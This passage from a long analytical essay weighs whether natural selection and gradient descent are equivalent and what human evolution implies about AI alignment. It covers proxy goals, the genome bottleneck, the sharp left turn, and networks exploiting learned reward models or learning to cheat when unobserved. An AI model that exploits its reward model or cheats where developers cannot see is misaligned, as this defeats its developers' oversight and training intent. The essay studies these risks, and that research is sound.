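The proof of mathematical equivalence covers the update rule, which applies to breeding as much as to wild evolution. A pessimist who uses the equivalence to cite humans as evidence must therefore also accept bred dogs and foxes as evidence. Breeding also resembles training more closely than wild evolution does in its objective and environment. The pessimist may still argue that the human case matters more, for example because humans are intelligent and dogs are not, but that argument doesn't follow from the equivalence.

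Optimists face the same test. If they say that selection and gradient descent are too different for human evolution to tell us about AI, they can't offer dogs as reassurance, because dogs are also a product of selection. A looser standard of similarity might make dogs relevant, but it would probably make humans relevant too. Optimists who argue that gradient descent is better than breeding because it is more exact need results about neural networks, since dogs are no evidence for a claim about how the two processes differ.

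None of this affects the possibility claim, which needs only one failure. The frequency claim has to count both successes and failures, and the contrast between dogs and humans is weaker than it looks. People judge dogs a success mostly in homes much like those breeders selected them for, but they judge humans a failure after contraception and food technology had changed human life. Dogs have faced only mild versions of the kind of change that exposed the failure in humans, such as growing up without people. A puppy that meets no humans in its first three months or so usually remains afraid of them, despite thousands of years of selection for living with us.

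## Whether the two processes have the same kind of objective

A breeder can select for the same trait for decades, and a developer can keep the same loss throughout a training run. Natural selection may not have had a constant objective while it was shaping humans. The proofs assume a fixed fitness function, and the argument from evolution depends on this assumption more than on any of the others, because humans can't have failed to adopt a fixed objective if there wasn't one.

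### Fitness as an input and as a result

In the amoeba model, the modeller chooses the score $F$ as an input. Biologists normally use "fitness" for a result of the process, the number of offspring an individual can expect to produce. *Frequency-dependent fitness induces multistability in coevolutionary dynamics* (2012) defines it this way. That number depends on the whole process, including the weather, the competitors and how strict selection is.

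Score and biological fitness differ even within the model. In the map example, an eastward mutant had a score advantage of 0.1 and, with $\beta = 4$, won about 60 per cent of its contests. Doubling $\beta$ raises this to about 69 per cent, which increases the mutant's expected number of surviving descendants without changing its score. Because exactly one offspring survives each contest, every parent leaves one survivor per generation, however high $F$ is. The population's average biological fitness therefore stays at 1, so it is not the quantity that rises in the proof.

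Defenders of the equivalence reply that in Darwin's time "fitness" meant how well an organism was fitted to its surroundings, and that $F$ models this older sense. This is a fair defence of the model, but step 1 of the argument from evolution is about inclusive genetic fitness, which is a count of gene copies and therefore a measure of results.

Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that this distinction undermines step 1. He imagines someone breeding moths for a light colour. In one generation, each copy of the gene variant for lightness becomes 45 copies, and each copy of the variant for darkness becomes 32.5. These numbers are the variants' fitnesses, and they measure how strongly the breeder favoured lightness. It would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness, since anything he selected for would have ended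 up with the higher number. Sotala argues that the same is true when birds do the selecting. Natural selection favours particular traits, such as camouflage or care for the young, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

On this view, we should compare human goals with the traits that selection favoured, and the two seem to match quite well. Most parents, for example, still go to great trouble to keep their children alive. But this standard is very easy to meet. Selection favoured a taste for sugar and people still have one, so the sweet tooth also counts as a success. A developer would not be reassured if her AI had learned to pursue something that only accompanied her intended goal in training, as sweetness once accompanied nutrition.

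### A game with no fixed score

Even someone who treats fitness as an input may be unable to write down a fixed function for it, because an organism's success often depends on what other organisms are doing. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and experiments have found it in many natural systems.

The hawk–dove game, in which selection lowered average fitness, shows why. In its general form, the animals compete in pairs for a prize worth $V$, and a hawk that loses a fight suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by $C$. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, two doves get $V/2$ each, a hawk facing a dove gets $V$ while the dove gets 0, and two hawks get $(V-C)/2$ each on average. Setting $V = 2$ and $C = 4$ gives the payoffs used earlier of 1, 2, 0 and −1.

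Suppose a share $h$ of the population are hawks and the animals meet at random. Then

$$W_{\text{hawk}} = -h + 2(1-h) = 2 - 3h \qquad\qquad W_{\text{dove}} = 1 - h$$

and the average payoff is $\bar W = 1 - 2h^2$.

| Share of hawks | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

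Hawks stop spreading once they make up half the population, because both types then do equally well. Both payoffs have fallen by then, even though the prize and the harm from injury have stayed the same.

No fixed pair of scores could produce this result, because the type with the higher score would eliminate the other. Instead, each type outscores the other when it is rare. A dove among hawks, for example, gets 0, while the hawks average −1.

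Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, split the change in average fitness into two terms:

$$\frac{d\bar W}{dt} = V_A + E(\delta W)$$

The first term, $V_A$, is the variance in fitness. It is the gain in average fitness from fitter types becoming more common, and it is never negative. The second term is the average change in the types' own fitness as the mix of types shifts, and it can be positive or negative. When a quarter of the animals are hawks, the first term adds about 0.05 per unit of time and the second subtracts about 0.14, so average fitness falls.

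The first term is the subject of Ronald Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which many biologists took to mean that populations always become better adapted. William Hamilton relied on that reading when he proposed that selection maximises inclusive fitness, according to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*. So the objective in step 1 comes from an interpretation that later work on frequency dependence weakened. Fisher protested in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of average fitness. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank 2026) explains that Fisher wanted to isolate the direct effect of selection, so he held each gene's average effect on fitness constant while gene frequencies changed. Frank compares this with gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to the effect that changing it would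 have if all the other weights stayed the same.

The same thing can happen outside a game. In an example Sotala takes from a textbook, some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The trunks spread because the shaded bushes die. Once every plant has a trunk, the trees shade one another and use so much energy growing wood that they produce less fruit than the bushes did. Svensson and Connallon add that such declines need not last. If crowding limits a population's numbers, average fitness eventually returns to the replacement level, at which the population neither grows nor shrinks.

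In the hawk–dove game, selection always raises another quantity, the product $h(1-h)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when hawks are half the population. But this product describes the mix of a whole population, so it can't serve as a score for a genome. In other cases, not even a population-level quantity always rises. Sotala describes bacteria that make a toxin together with its antidote and kill off their competitors. When only immune bacteria remain, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. Then the antidote is a waste too, and bacteria that make neither replace them. Now none of the bacteria are immune, so making the toxin is an advantage again. Selection can't have been raising a fixed measure of the population throughout this cycle, because the measure would return to its old value whenever the population returned to its old state.

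The mix of types barely changes over short periods, so each type's payoff is nearly constant and the proofs still apply. Defenders of the equivalence therefore describe real natural selection as equivalent to SGD in the short run but, in the long run, more like self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself.

### Which stages of AI training have a fixed objective

We can test whether an objective is fixed by storing a copy of the network part-way through training and scoring it again later. If the objective is fixed, the copy gets the same score, apart from sampling noise. In the biological version of this test, a hawk's score changes from 2 among doves to 0.5 once half the population are hawks, so the objective is not fixed.

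The main stages of training a language model, with self-play added, come out like this:

| Stage | What sets the score | Does a stored copy keep its score? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | A body of text | Yes, until engineers change the text |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | An answer key or a set of tests | Yes, while the problems stay the same |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | A second network that predicts people's ratings | Yes, until someone updates the second network |
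| Self-play | The current opponent | No |

Next-token prediction, or guessing the next word, fits the assumption best because its loss depends only on the weights and the text. Engineers often change the mixture of texts late in this stage, for example by adding more mathematics and code, but this replaces one fixed function with another. The biological counterpart is a change in climate, which can shift the optimal traits for a species without the species having caused the shift. Pathiraja and Wacker write fitness in such cases as closeness to an optimum that moves over time, and they distinguish this from fitness that depends on the rest of the population.

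In reinforcement learning, the network produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes a version in which a fixed program compares answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions and runs the model's code against tests. The network trains on its own answers, so the training examples change as the network does. But the objective is fixed, because a stored copy of the network would solve the same share of the problems whenever someone tested it.

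A learned reward model stays fixed only as long as its weights do. If developers notice that the network has found a way to exploit the reward model, they can collect new ratings and retrain the reward model, after which the same answers score lower. The objective then changes in response to what the network has learned, a little like payoffs in the hawk–dove game. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when training R1 to reason, because it expected the network to exploit them. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its model Kimi K2 describes a judge that keeps learning during reinforcement learning, so its scores could shift without developers stepping in to retrain it.

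Self-play fails the test. A Go program that plays its current self wins about half its games however good it gets, so its average score doesn't measure progress. Average fitness in a crowded population is uninformative for a similar reason. A stored copy of the Go program that once won half its games would lose nearly all of them to a much later version. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, applies a form of self-play to language models. The model sets itself programming problems and solves them. It gets more reward for setting problems that it usually fails, and none for those that it always or never solves, so a problem that brought a reward early in training may bring none later.

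People disagree about whether self-play lacks a fixed objective in every sense. A commenter on Sotala's essay compared evolution to AlphaGo, a Go program that improved by playing itself. A tactic may earn rewards early in training and stop earning them once opponents learn to defend against it. Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, and only its strategies changed. He thought the toxic bacteria were more like a program that is rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. The commenter's argument seems stronger. At every stage of the cycle, the bacteria that outgrew the others spread, and making a toxin was a tactic that sometimes helped them do so. If AlphaGo's objective counts as constant because winning always meant the same thing, evolution's objective does too.

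But the two processes differ at the level of detail the proofs require. A fixed fitness function describes next-token prediction quite well and human evolution rather badly, because our ancestors' success depended heavily on rivals, mates and allies. Pessimists who use the proofs to connect AI training with human evolution therefore have to explain why evolution's changing objective didn't matter.

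### How much a moving objective weakens the human case

Natural selection favoured dark peppered moths in England when soot blackened the trees, and light ones again when the air got cleaner. A developer who trains a network to classify pictures doesn't reverse the criteria like this. Sotala is cautiously optimistic because of this difference. If evolution had no constant target, it is unsurprising that humans don't pursue one, and an AI system with a constant target should be more likely to do what its developers selected it for.

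The commenter replies that the moths' colour didn't change at random. Selection favoured whichever colour helped moths survive and reproduce, and in that sense it selected for the same thing throughout. A breeder instead chooses the colour first, and that choice makes the colour fitter. *The purpose of adaptation* defends a related view, that selection makes organisms look as if their purpose were to maximise their fitness, though they do so imperfectly.

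This reply is not circular, because "helped moths reproduce" means more than that the moths did reproduce. Anyone who knew the colour of the tree trunks and how birds hunt could have predicted, before counting any moths, which ones would reproduce most. Reproduction was therefore a real and lasting pressure, even though no fixed function of the genome describes it.

A lasting pressure can build up even while the objective moves. Suppose a species has two traits, care for its young and darkness of colour, and the step size is 0.1. More care always helps, with a slope of 1. A darker colour helps for 50 generations, with a slope of 3, and then hurts for the next 50, with a slope of −3. Over the 100 generations, care rises by 10, while colour rises by 15 and then falls by 15. Only care changes overall, even though the pressure on colour was three times as strong in every generation.

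Human ancestors faced many such lasting pressures, including those to eat, have sex and keep children alive, and humans have strong drives to do all of these. People mostly lack the further aim of leaving more copies of their genes, which these drives served. That mismatch needs some explanation even if the objective changed over time. But lasting pressures did produce lasting drives towards the things they directly rewarded, which gives optimists some support as well.

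Sotala also disputes how large the mismatch is. Foragers have long had smaller families than farmers, because children are a burden to people on the move and useful on a farm. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births that two fieldworkers recorded ended in infanticide. He concludes that humans have always weighed children against other things, and that contraception is a new way of doing so. The evidence shows that small families are not new, but a forager who could carry only one infant may have left more surviving descendants by not trying to raise two. Most couples in rich countries could raise more children than they have, so this doesn't explain their small families.

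Sotala accepts a weak form of the argument from evolution, that a behaviour can persist after it stops serving the purpose for which selection favoured it. He rejects a strong form, that human history gives reason to expect an AI system to depart so far from its training objective that its behaviour becomes unrecognisable. The commenter regards the weak form as the whole argument and says it never depended on a constant objective. That seems right for the possibility claim. The lack of a constant objective weakens the frequency claim more, because changes in the objective may have caused some of the gap between human goals and genetic fitness, and a training run with a fixed loss would have no such changes.

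It would still have the other causes. The network learned to rate confident falsehoods at 0.9 even though its loss was fixed and training had reduced that loss to zero.

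## Genomes and weights, generations and lifetimes

Natural selection and gradient descent adjust different things, even when the training loss is fixed. Selection changes which genes are common. Genes guide the growth of a brain, which then learns for decades, and a person's behaviour depends on both the genes and the learning. Gradient descent directly changes the weights of the network that produces the behaviour. Some critics therefore think the limit equivalence pairs natural selection with the wrong part of machine learning, even if the proof is correct.

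### Hyperparameters for minds

1a3orn made this objection in a comment on So8res's essay, writing that "evolution does not grow minds, it grows hyperparameters for minds". Hyperparameters are the settings engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. On this view, a genome determines how a brain will learn and which experiences will feel good, and the brain learns the rest from experience. People come to like ice cream because they eat some and it tastes good. 1a3orn thinks misalignment looks much less likely when we describe the process this way, because people's liking for ice cream comes from the reward they received when they ate it.

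In the LessWrong post *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) raised the same doubt as a question. Selection shaped the brain's architecture, its initial connections and its learning rules. One of those rules is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens or weakens the connection between two neurons depending on which fired first. Gradient descent is also a learning rule, and engineers choose it. So its closest counterpart in biology might be a rule like this one, with natural selection corresponding to the engineers.

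The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answered that this was basically correct. He had already set out the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, an inner algorithm plays the game and an outer algorithm edits it to play better. In human evolution, the inner algorithm was the brain's and the outer one was natural selection. But the brain's algorithm is mostly a learning algorithm, while the Pac-Man player may learn nothing as it plays.

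How much this matters depends on how much of a human mind comes from learning. Byrnes gives learning within a lifetime a larger role than psychologists such as Steven Pinker do, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to Pinker. One argument for Byrnes's view is that the genome can't directly make people afraid of death, because the concept of death forms in an unpredictable place in each brain and no gene could be linked to it in advance. A critic replies that selection can produce the fear without such a link, because gene variants that happen to produce brains that avoid death will spread, however indirect their effect.

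### How much slack indirection leaves

The chain rule of calculus shows what the indirection does. Let $g$ be the genome, $w$ the brain after a lifetime of learning, and $F(w)$ the fitness that results. In the limit of small mutations, selection moves the genome along the gradient of fitness with respect to $g$, which is

$$\nabla_g F = J^\top \nabla_w F$$

The matrix $J$ records how much each feature of the finished brain changes when each gene changes. If the environment stays the same, a genetic step of size $\eta$ changes the next generation's brains by about

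$$\Delta w = \eta\, J J^\top\, \nabla_w F$$

Gradient ascent on fitness, applied directly to the brain, would give $\Delta w = \eta\,\nabla_w F$. Adjusting the genome instead multiplies the gradient by $JJ^\top$. As a result, selection doesn't change a feature of the brain that no gene affects, and two features change together if a single gene affects both.

Suppose one gene sets how much pleasure people get from sweetness, $r$, and people learn to like each food in proportion to its sweetness. Fruit has a sweetness of 1 and ice cream has a sweetness of 3, so the learned likings are $r$ and $3r$. If the ideal liking for fruit is 1 and our ancestors never encounter ice cream, selection brings $r$ to 1, and their descendants like ice cream three times as much as fruit.

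Now suppose that ice cream had been around all along, and that the ideal liking for it was 0. Selection would then lower the total error

$$\frac{1}{2}(r-1)^2 + \frac{1}{2}(3r)^2$$

which is smallest at $r = 0.1$. People would hardly like fruit, at 0.1, and would still like ice cream more, at 0.3. Gradient descent on the two likings themselves would reach 1 and 0. So the ancestral environment is only part of the reason for the human sweet tooth in this example, because even a perfect environment couldn't have corrected it through one gene. A second gene that made cold food less pleasant could have, but a suitable mutation would have to arise first.

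In the discussion of the equivalence, a commenter called this looseness optimisation "slack". Selection acts on genomes through their effects on what minds learn and do, but those effects are indirect and depend heavily on the surroundings. The commenter argued that this slack allowed human minds with language to change the world far faster than selection could respond. By default SGD leaves no such slack, because it acts directly on the associations and reflexes inside the network. Pope adds that evolution, unlike a developer, can't step in while an organism is learning something bad for its fitness.

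The limit equivalence relates selection on genomes to gradient ascent on genomes, and it holds for any $J$. It would justify treating evolution as a gradient method for tuning hyperparameters. To extend the comparison to SGD on a network's weights, a pessimist has to argue separately that $J$ doesn't matter.

The distinction matters a good deal for the frequency claim, though not for the possibility claim, which is why some defenders call it a nitpick. In the ice cream example, the indirection alone produced a mismatch that direct adjustment would have removed.

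Oliver Sourbut gave two replies. The first is that training on human feedback also has indirection, because it uses a reward model. He compares the reward model to the more hard-coded parts of the brain and the language model to the parts that learn more flexibly. This is a fair description, but the indirection is in a different place from the genome's. A flawed reward model changes the objective, and gradient descent then fits the network directly to the changed objective. The genome's indirection limits how well selection can fit a mind to any objective, even a perfect one. Both can leave a system with the wrong goal, but better feedback would fix only the problem with the reward model.

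Another reply to 1a3orn accepts that evolution designs learners but argues that the worry is still justified. In its thought experiment, a designer called Ev planned the human brain 100,000 years ago and wanted people to spread their genes. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm, made injury painful and sugar pleasant, tested the design on the savannah and left it to run. Today some people care intensely about tattoos or the position of Jupiter. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, and others satisfy the drive to explore she gave them by playing video games indoors. Ev corresponds to AI developers and a human lifetime to a training run, so even developers who design every reward themselves should expect surprises.

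This version no longer depends on natural selection, so the equivalence doesn't support it. It also assumes that Ev never comes back to check. The reply's defense of that assumption is a prediction that AI systems will eventually act and invent things on their own, without people following the details. That may well happen, but it depends on how people use AI, and human prehistory isn't much evidence about that.

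### Weights as genomes

Sourbut's second reply suggests comparing a network's weights with the genome instead, and what the network does after training with an organism's lifetime. Language models can pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and what the model learns this way is lost when the conversation ends. On this pairing, SGD corresponds to natural selection after all. Sourbut says he commonly used this pairing before training on human feedback became widespread, and he describes such analogies as loose but not baseless.

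Several people outside the dispute have made the same pairing. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that gradient descent is a poor match for human learning. A network needs far more text than a child hears, and training it on one skill can ruin another, whereas people rarely lose a skill suddenly. These differences make sense if training corresponds to the evolution of our species and in-context learning to what a person learns. The linguists van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, likewise describe language model training as evolution at computational speed in an environment made of text.

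Ku, Griffiths and Chan, in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*, apply a principle from evolutionary biology to transformers. Genes adapt to whatever stays the same over many generations, while learning within a lifetime handles what changes too fast for genes, provided there are reliable cues to learn from. In the analogy, what a network stores in its weights corresponds to what genes encode, and what it works out from its context corresponds to what an animal learns in its lifetime. Nobody has shown that the principle extends to goals. If it does, an aim that is the same in every training example should end up in the weights, while an aim that varies from one prompt to the next, such as doing what the present user asks, should lead the network to learn to read its aim from the prompt.

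The pairing of weights with genomes fits less well in size. Buckman concedes that language models already have more parameters than human DNA has letters, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much as the human genome's 750 megabytes. A commenter replied that the parameter count exaggerates the difference, because networks use dense layers to make computation fast and the functional part is probably much smaller. That part would still have to be about a thousand times smaller than the full network to fit in a genome.

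*A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* argues that the two cases are basically not analogous, for a related reason. A language model starts from a few kilobytes of code, gains nearly all its knowledge in training, and learns only a little from each prompt. In humans, an enormous amount of evolution produced a small genome, and a much shorter period of experience then produces most of what a person knows. So although a network's weights are fixed before use, like a genome, their contents are more like those of an educated brain.

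Weights also resemble a brain in how they form. If a person learns that a certain berry is poisonous, that knowledge is stored in her brain and doesn't get into her genes. Selection depends only on how many children she has. When a network trains on a sentence about the berry, the gradient update stores some information from the sentence in the weights.

The choice of pairing therefore depends on where an AI system's goals come from. If they are mostly in the weights when training ends, developers shape them directly, and the slack in human evolution has no close counterpart. If a system acquires new aims during long periods of work, from its context or its own notes, SGD shapes those aims only through the learner it produces, much as selection does. Today's chat assistants seem closer to the first case, but the second could become more common. Charlie Steiner made a similar point in his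 answer to CuriousApe11's question, where he thought evolution might be a better analogy than human learning for future systems that do a lot of meta-learning (learning how to learn).

### Why human abilities grew so quickly

The same two-level structure underlies a dispute about speed. Soares and others have predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities spread rapidly to many areas while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. The human precedent is that our ancestors' brains changed gradually for millions of years, and then civilisation arose very quickly by evolutionary standards. The dispute matters for goals because some pessimists think misbehaviour could first appear after such a leap.

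Pope argues that the human leap came from culture passing on some of what each generation learned, and that AI training lacks this cause. He supposes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, so a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to make one. Most animals' learning is lost when they die. If human culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, that is 120,000 updates' worth per generation, so Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

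That estimate assumes that a brain update and a generation of selection are equally informative, which is a guess. But the guess would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands for culture to be the slower process, and Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better.

On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, but most of what they learned was lost until culture began to preserve it. AI developers don't lose learning on that scale, because they put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the resulting weights.

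Counting the steps in each process helps to show where they differ. Kevin Langergraber and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the human and chimpanzee lineages split at least 7 to 8 million years ago. Generations average about 25 years in chimpanzees and 29 in humans, which gives roughly 240,000 to 320,000 generations since the split. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gives a schedule of 1.2 million optimiser steps for the main stage of training the largest model.

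| | Human lineage since the split | Llama 3.1 405B, main stage |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the outer process | About 240,000 to 320,000 generations | About 1.2 million optimiser steps |
| Learning within one step | About 1.2 billion updates per brain, on Pope's assumptions | At most about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of context per text |
| What the next step inherits | Genes, and later culture | All the weights |

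In the outer processes, the model's number of training steps is within a factor of about five of our ancestors' number of generations. The inner processes, in the second row, differ far more. A single human lifetime contains some 4,000 times as many brain updates as there have been generations since the split. Even if we count every token of context as an update, the model's inner process has about 150,000 times fewer updates than a human's. The steps aren't equivalent units, though. One optimiser step in the later part of Llama's training used about 16 million tokens and adjusted every weight.

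Pope concludes that developers could reproduce the human leap only by building an inner learner whose objective did not include what they wanted, giving it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and leaving it unsupervised. He compares this very odd design to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps, and other carmakers would learn nothing from that company's exploding cars. Researchers have tried training methods with an inner and an outer loop. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner loop as on the outer, but later work got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computation.

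He doesn't rule out very fast progress in AI. AI systems could speed up AI research or gather new training data for themselves. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study beforehand, because researchers can already run small-scale versions of both. He considers the second route riskier, since a model that repeatedly chooses its own data might drift away from human values.

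### Replies to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Pope's conditions are far too strict. He argues that an inner learner would be just as dangerous if nobody had created it deliberately, and that it wouldn't need a billion times the optimisation of the outer process, because being better at the relevant things would be enough. He adds that supervision might not help, since selection has continued to act on human cultures without keeping them aimed at reproduction.

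Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's two routes to fast progress are more like human culture than Pope admits. AI systems that do AI research resemble people who work out how to teach others, and AI systems that collect data for later ones resemble parents who choose what their children learn. If an AI could do research as well as a human, only faster and in many copies, he sees no reason why progress couldn't speed up by orders of magnitude. This is a good objection to the claim that AI progress will be less abrupt, but as Mowshowitz says, it doesn't depend on the evolutionary parallel. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* suggests that arguing for the sharp left turn without mentioning evolution could have avoided the debate.

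His most general reply is that our actual history must be at least a little worrying as evidence about AI, because a different history would have been reassuring. If civilisation had developed smoothly over millions of years and people consciously tried to spread their genes, everyone would feel somewhat better about AI.

Pope can answer that this was true only before we knew why the leap happened. Once we know the cause, and know that AI training lacks it, the leap has nothing more to tell us. That is correct if we are certain of the cause, but less certainty leaves some of the evidence standing. Suppose someone gives a sharp leap in AI a 50 per cent chance before considering human history. She is 80 per cent sure of Pope's explanation, and thinks that if it is wrong the human leap should raise her estimate to 67 per cent. Her overall estimate is then

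$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 67\% \approx 53\%$$

So Mowshowitz is right that the human leap remains evidence, and Pope may still be right that it is weak.

Another critic disputes the explanation itself. Animals pass things on without genes in many ways, including hormones in the womb, symbiotic microbes, altered surroundings such as beaver dams, and above all imitation. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches the same action. With so many means of copying available, it would be strange if an enormous benefit from passing on learning had gone unused for so long. The critic suspects that something else changed first. Perhaps cultural practices began to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, and this new kind of evolution produced the use of fire, symbolic language and trade.

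In his rejoinder, Pope distinguishes a fixed amount of inherited learning from a growing one. Suppose genes gain $a$ units of useful information per generation. If parents also pass on a fixed amount $c$, then after $n$ generations the total is

$$an + c$$

and the lineage is ahead by the same amount for ever. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn from their mothers to crack nuts with stones, but the technique has improved little over the generations. If each generation instead adds $b$ units to what it received, the total is

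$$(a+b)\,n$$

and a large $b$ soon dwarfs everything that genes have contributed. On this view, the older channels were already full, and human culture was the first whose capacity kept growing.

This explains how animals could have teaching and imitation without a civilisation. It doesn't explain why the channel began to grow in humans, which the critic thinks nobody understands. To show why that matters, the critic imagines a world where reciting one exact string of 128 bits gives a 50 per cent fitness advantage. The ancestors in that world could have plenty of capacity for passing on knowledge and still see no change until somebody found the string by chance. If human culture began in a similar way, a sudden leap wouldn't require the huge waste of learning that Pope describes.

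The critic also doubts that AI training is as free of waste as Pope believes. If someone explained a new idea to GPT-4 and then opened a new chat, the model would have no record of it. If in-context learning corresponds to learning within a lifetime, the end of each conversation causes the kind of loss that death caused for humans before culture. One conversation involves far less learning than a human life, but a popular model has millions of conversations a day. Developers can already recover part of the loss by training on transcripts or letting a model keep notes. They can measure on AI systems whether recovering the rest would bring a leap or a modest improvement.

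The critic's view of evolution gives pessimists limited support. The critic accepts that genetic evolution producing brains is a reasonable example of one optimiser producing another, but adds that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except humans. If that is right, culture contributed a lot to the human mismatch, which is not the usual result when selection produces a brain.

### New environments or new training runs

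Pope uses the two levels to question the mismatch as well as the leap. He objects to the usual description of humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then deployed in another, because a modern brain was never trained on the savannah. Modern and ancestral brains each learned from scratch, but only the modern ones did so in a world with ice cream and contraception. He therefore treats them as separate training runs on different data, which nobody would expect to produce the same behaviour. If he is right, human history is no evidence about how a single trained AI system behaves when its surroundings change.

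This is right about learned tastes but not about the drives behind them. Newborn babies already respond to sweetness, so the response comes from a genome that selection shaped long before anyone made ice cream. That genome is now in an environment it didn't evolve in.

Mowshowitz accepts Pope's description for the sake of argument and finds it no more reassuring. If goals depend entirely on the details of each training run, every new AI system, with new data and new methods, is another chance for them to come out wrong. Anyone who argues this way has a reason to study training runs closely, but can no longer use human evolution to estimate how often those runs go wrong.

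### Two readings of a small genome

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that selection adjusts a genome and gradient descent adjusts a mind, and they think this difference makes AI more dangerous. In the online companion to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they argue that the genome's small size shaped honesty as it did friendship. The genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying pays, and our ancestors needed to look honest before they were clever enough to judge which lies were safe. Genes for actually caring about honesty were a compact solution. Gradient descent is under much less pressure to find compact solutions, because a network has much more space.

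They estimate that our ancestors gained only a handful of bits per generation from selection. At five bits per generation, 300,000 generations would give 1.5 million bits, which is less than 200 kilobytes. That may be too low. The physicist David MacKay calculated that in a simple model, sexual reproduction lets a population gain up to about $\sqrt{G}$ bits per generation, where $G$ is the number of bits in the genome. With 100 million useful bits, that would be up to about 10,000 bits per generation. But the total has to fit in a genome of 750 megabytes, which also has to build the rest of the body and contains a lot of repetition, so the genome is a bottleneck on either estimate.

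A genome's limited space could favour friendship. Suppose an animal faces 1,000 kinds of social situation. Treating a friend well benefits the animal in 950 of them, and cheating benefits it in the other 50 because nobody would find out. A general drive to care about friends takes 100 bits to encode, and each exception takes 20. A genome with 200 bits to spare has room for the drive and five exceptions, so the animal treats its friends well in 995 of the 1,000 situations. A neural network with 10,000 bits to spare has room for the drive and all 50 exceptions, which take 1,100 bits in total, so it can cheat whenever cheating is to its benefit.

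Optimists can point out that the exceptions came from the rewards. If developers penalise cheating in all 1,000 situations, any exception raises the loss, so extra space doesn't lead the network to learn one. Extra space can even help, because good behaviour has exceptions too, such as breaking a promise of secrecy to save someone's life. If there were 50 such exceptions, the network could store them all, but the genome would have room for only five.

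Whether the lack of a bottleneck is good or bad therefore depends partly on how well developers can judge behaviour. If they miss the 50 cases of cheating and reward the results, the network has room to learn them all. An animal with a small genome would have learned only a few, whatever its environment rewarded.

A small genome doesn't guarantee friendship either. Lions have genomes about the same size as ours, and they kill other lions' cubs. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that even most evolved organisms aren't like humans in this way, so for them the genome bottleneck is only one of several conditions that were needed. The bottleneck also helps explain why humans didn't end up with genetic fitness as a goal, since a genome has no practical way to encode that goal. A pessimist who says that gradient descent has no such bottleneck therefore has less reason to expect AI systems to miss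 their objective as humans did, but more reason to expect that if they do miss it, their goals won't resemble ours.

They add a second difference, which partly favours evolution. Selection can try out new ways of building an organism, while gradient descent only adjusts numbers within a fixed structure. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with about four sequential operations, so it performs at most about 500 sequential steps before producing the next token. They made a "wild guess" that language models of 2024 were huge collections of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structure. They noted in August 2025 that newer models already seemed less shallow, and models that reason in writing before they answer can take far more steps.

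A network with room for a great many patterns may not use all of it. In the example, a separate rule for each of the 1,000 situations would take 20,000 bits, and a drive to care takes 100. A large network has room for either, and both give the same loss if developers penalise all cheating, but they could lead to different behaviour in the first situation that training didn't include. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gradient descent retains some bias towards simpler solutions, and there is evidence that the bias can be strong. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported in 2017 that image classifiers could memorise a whole training set with random labels, yet similar networks trained on the correct labels did well on new images, so their spare capacity hadn't kept them from learning general patterns. But a network can learn general rules other than the intended one, as the classifiers that Ilyas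 and colleagues studied often did.

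## What experiments show about evolved and gradient-trained networks

Comparing humans with language models can't isolate the effect of the update rule, because they differ in too many other ways. An experiment can isolate it by training the same network twice, once with an evolutionary method and once with a gradient method, while keeping the objective, the trained parameters, the environment and the starting point the same. Apart from chance, any difference in the results then comes from the update rule, which is the only part of the process that the equivalence covers.

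Since 2025, several groups have compared evolution strategies (ES) with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used gradient-based form of reinforcement learning, on language models of up to 8 billion weights. These experiments are the nearest thing to a direct test, although they mostly measure skills, not goals.

### Noise in the weights or noise in the answers

At each step, ES makes $N$ copies of the model, adds a small random number to every weight of every copy, and scores the copies on the task. It then moves the original model towards the changes in copies that beat the average and away from the changes in copies that fell short:

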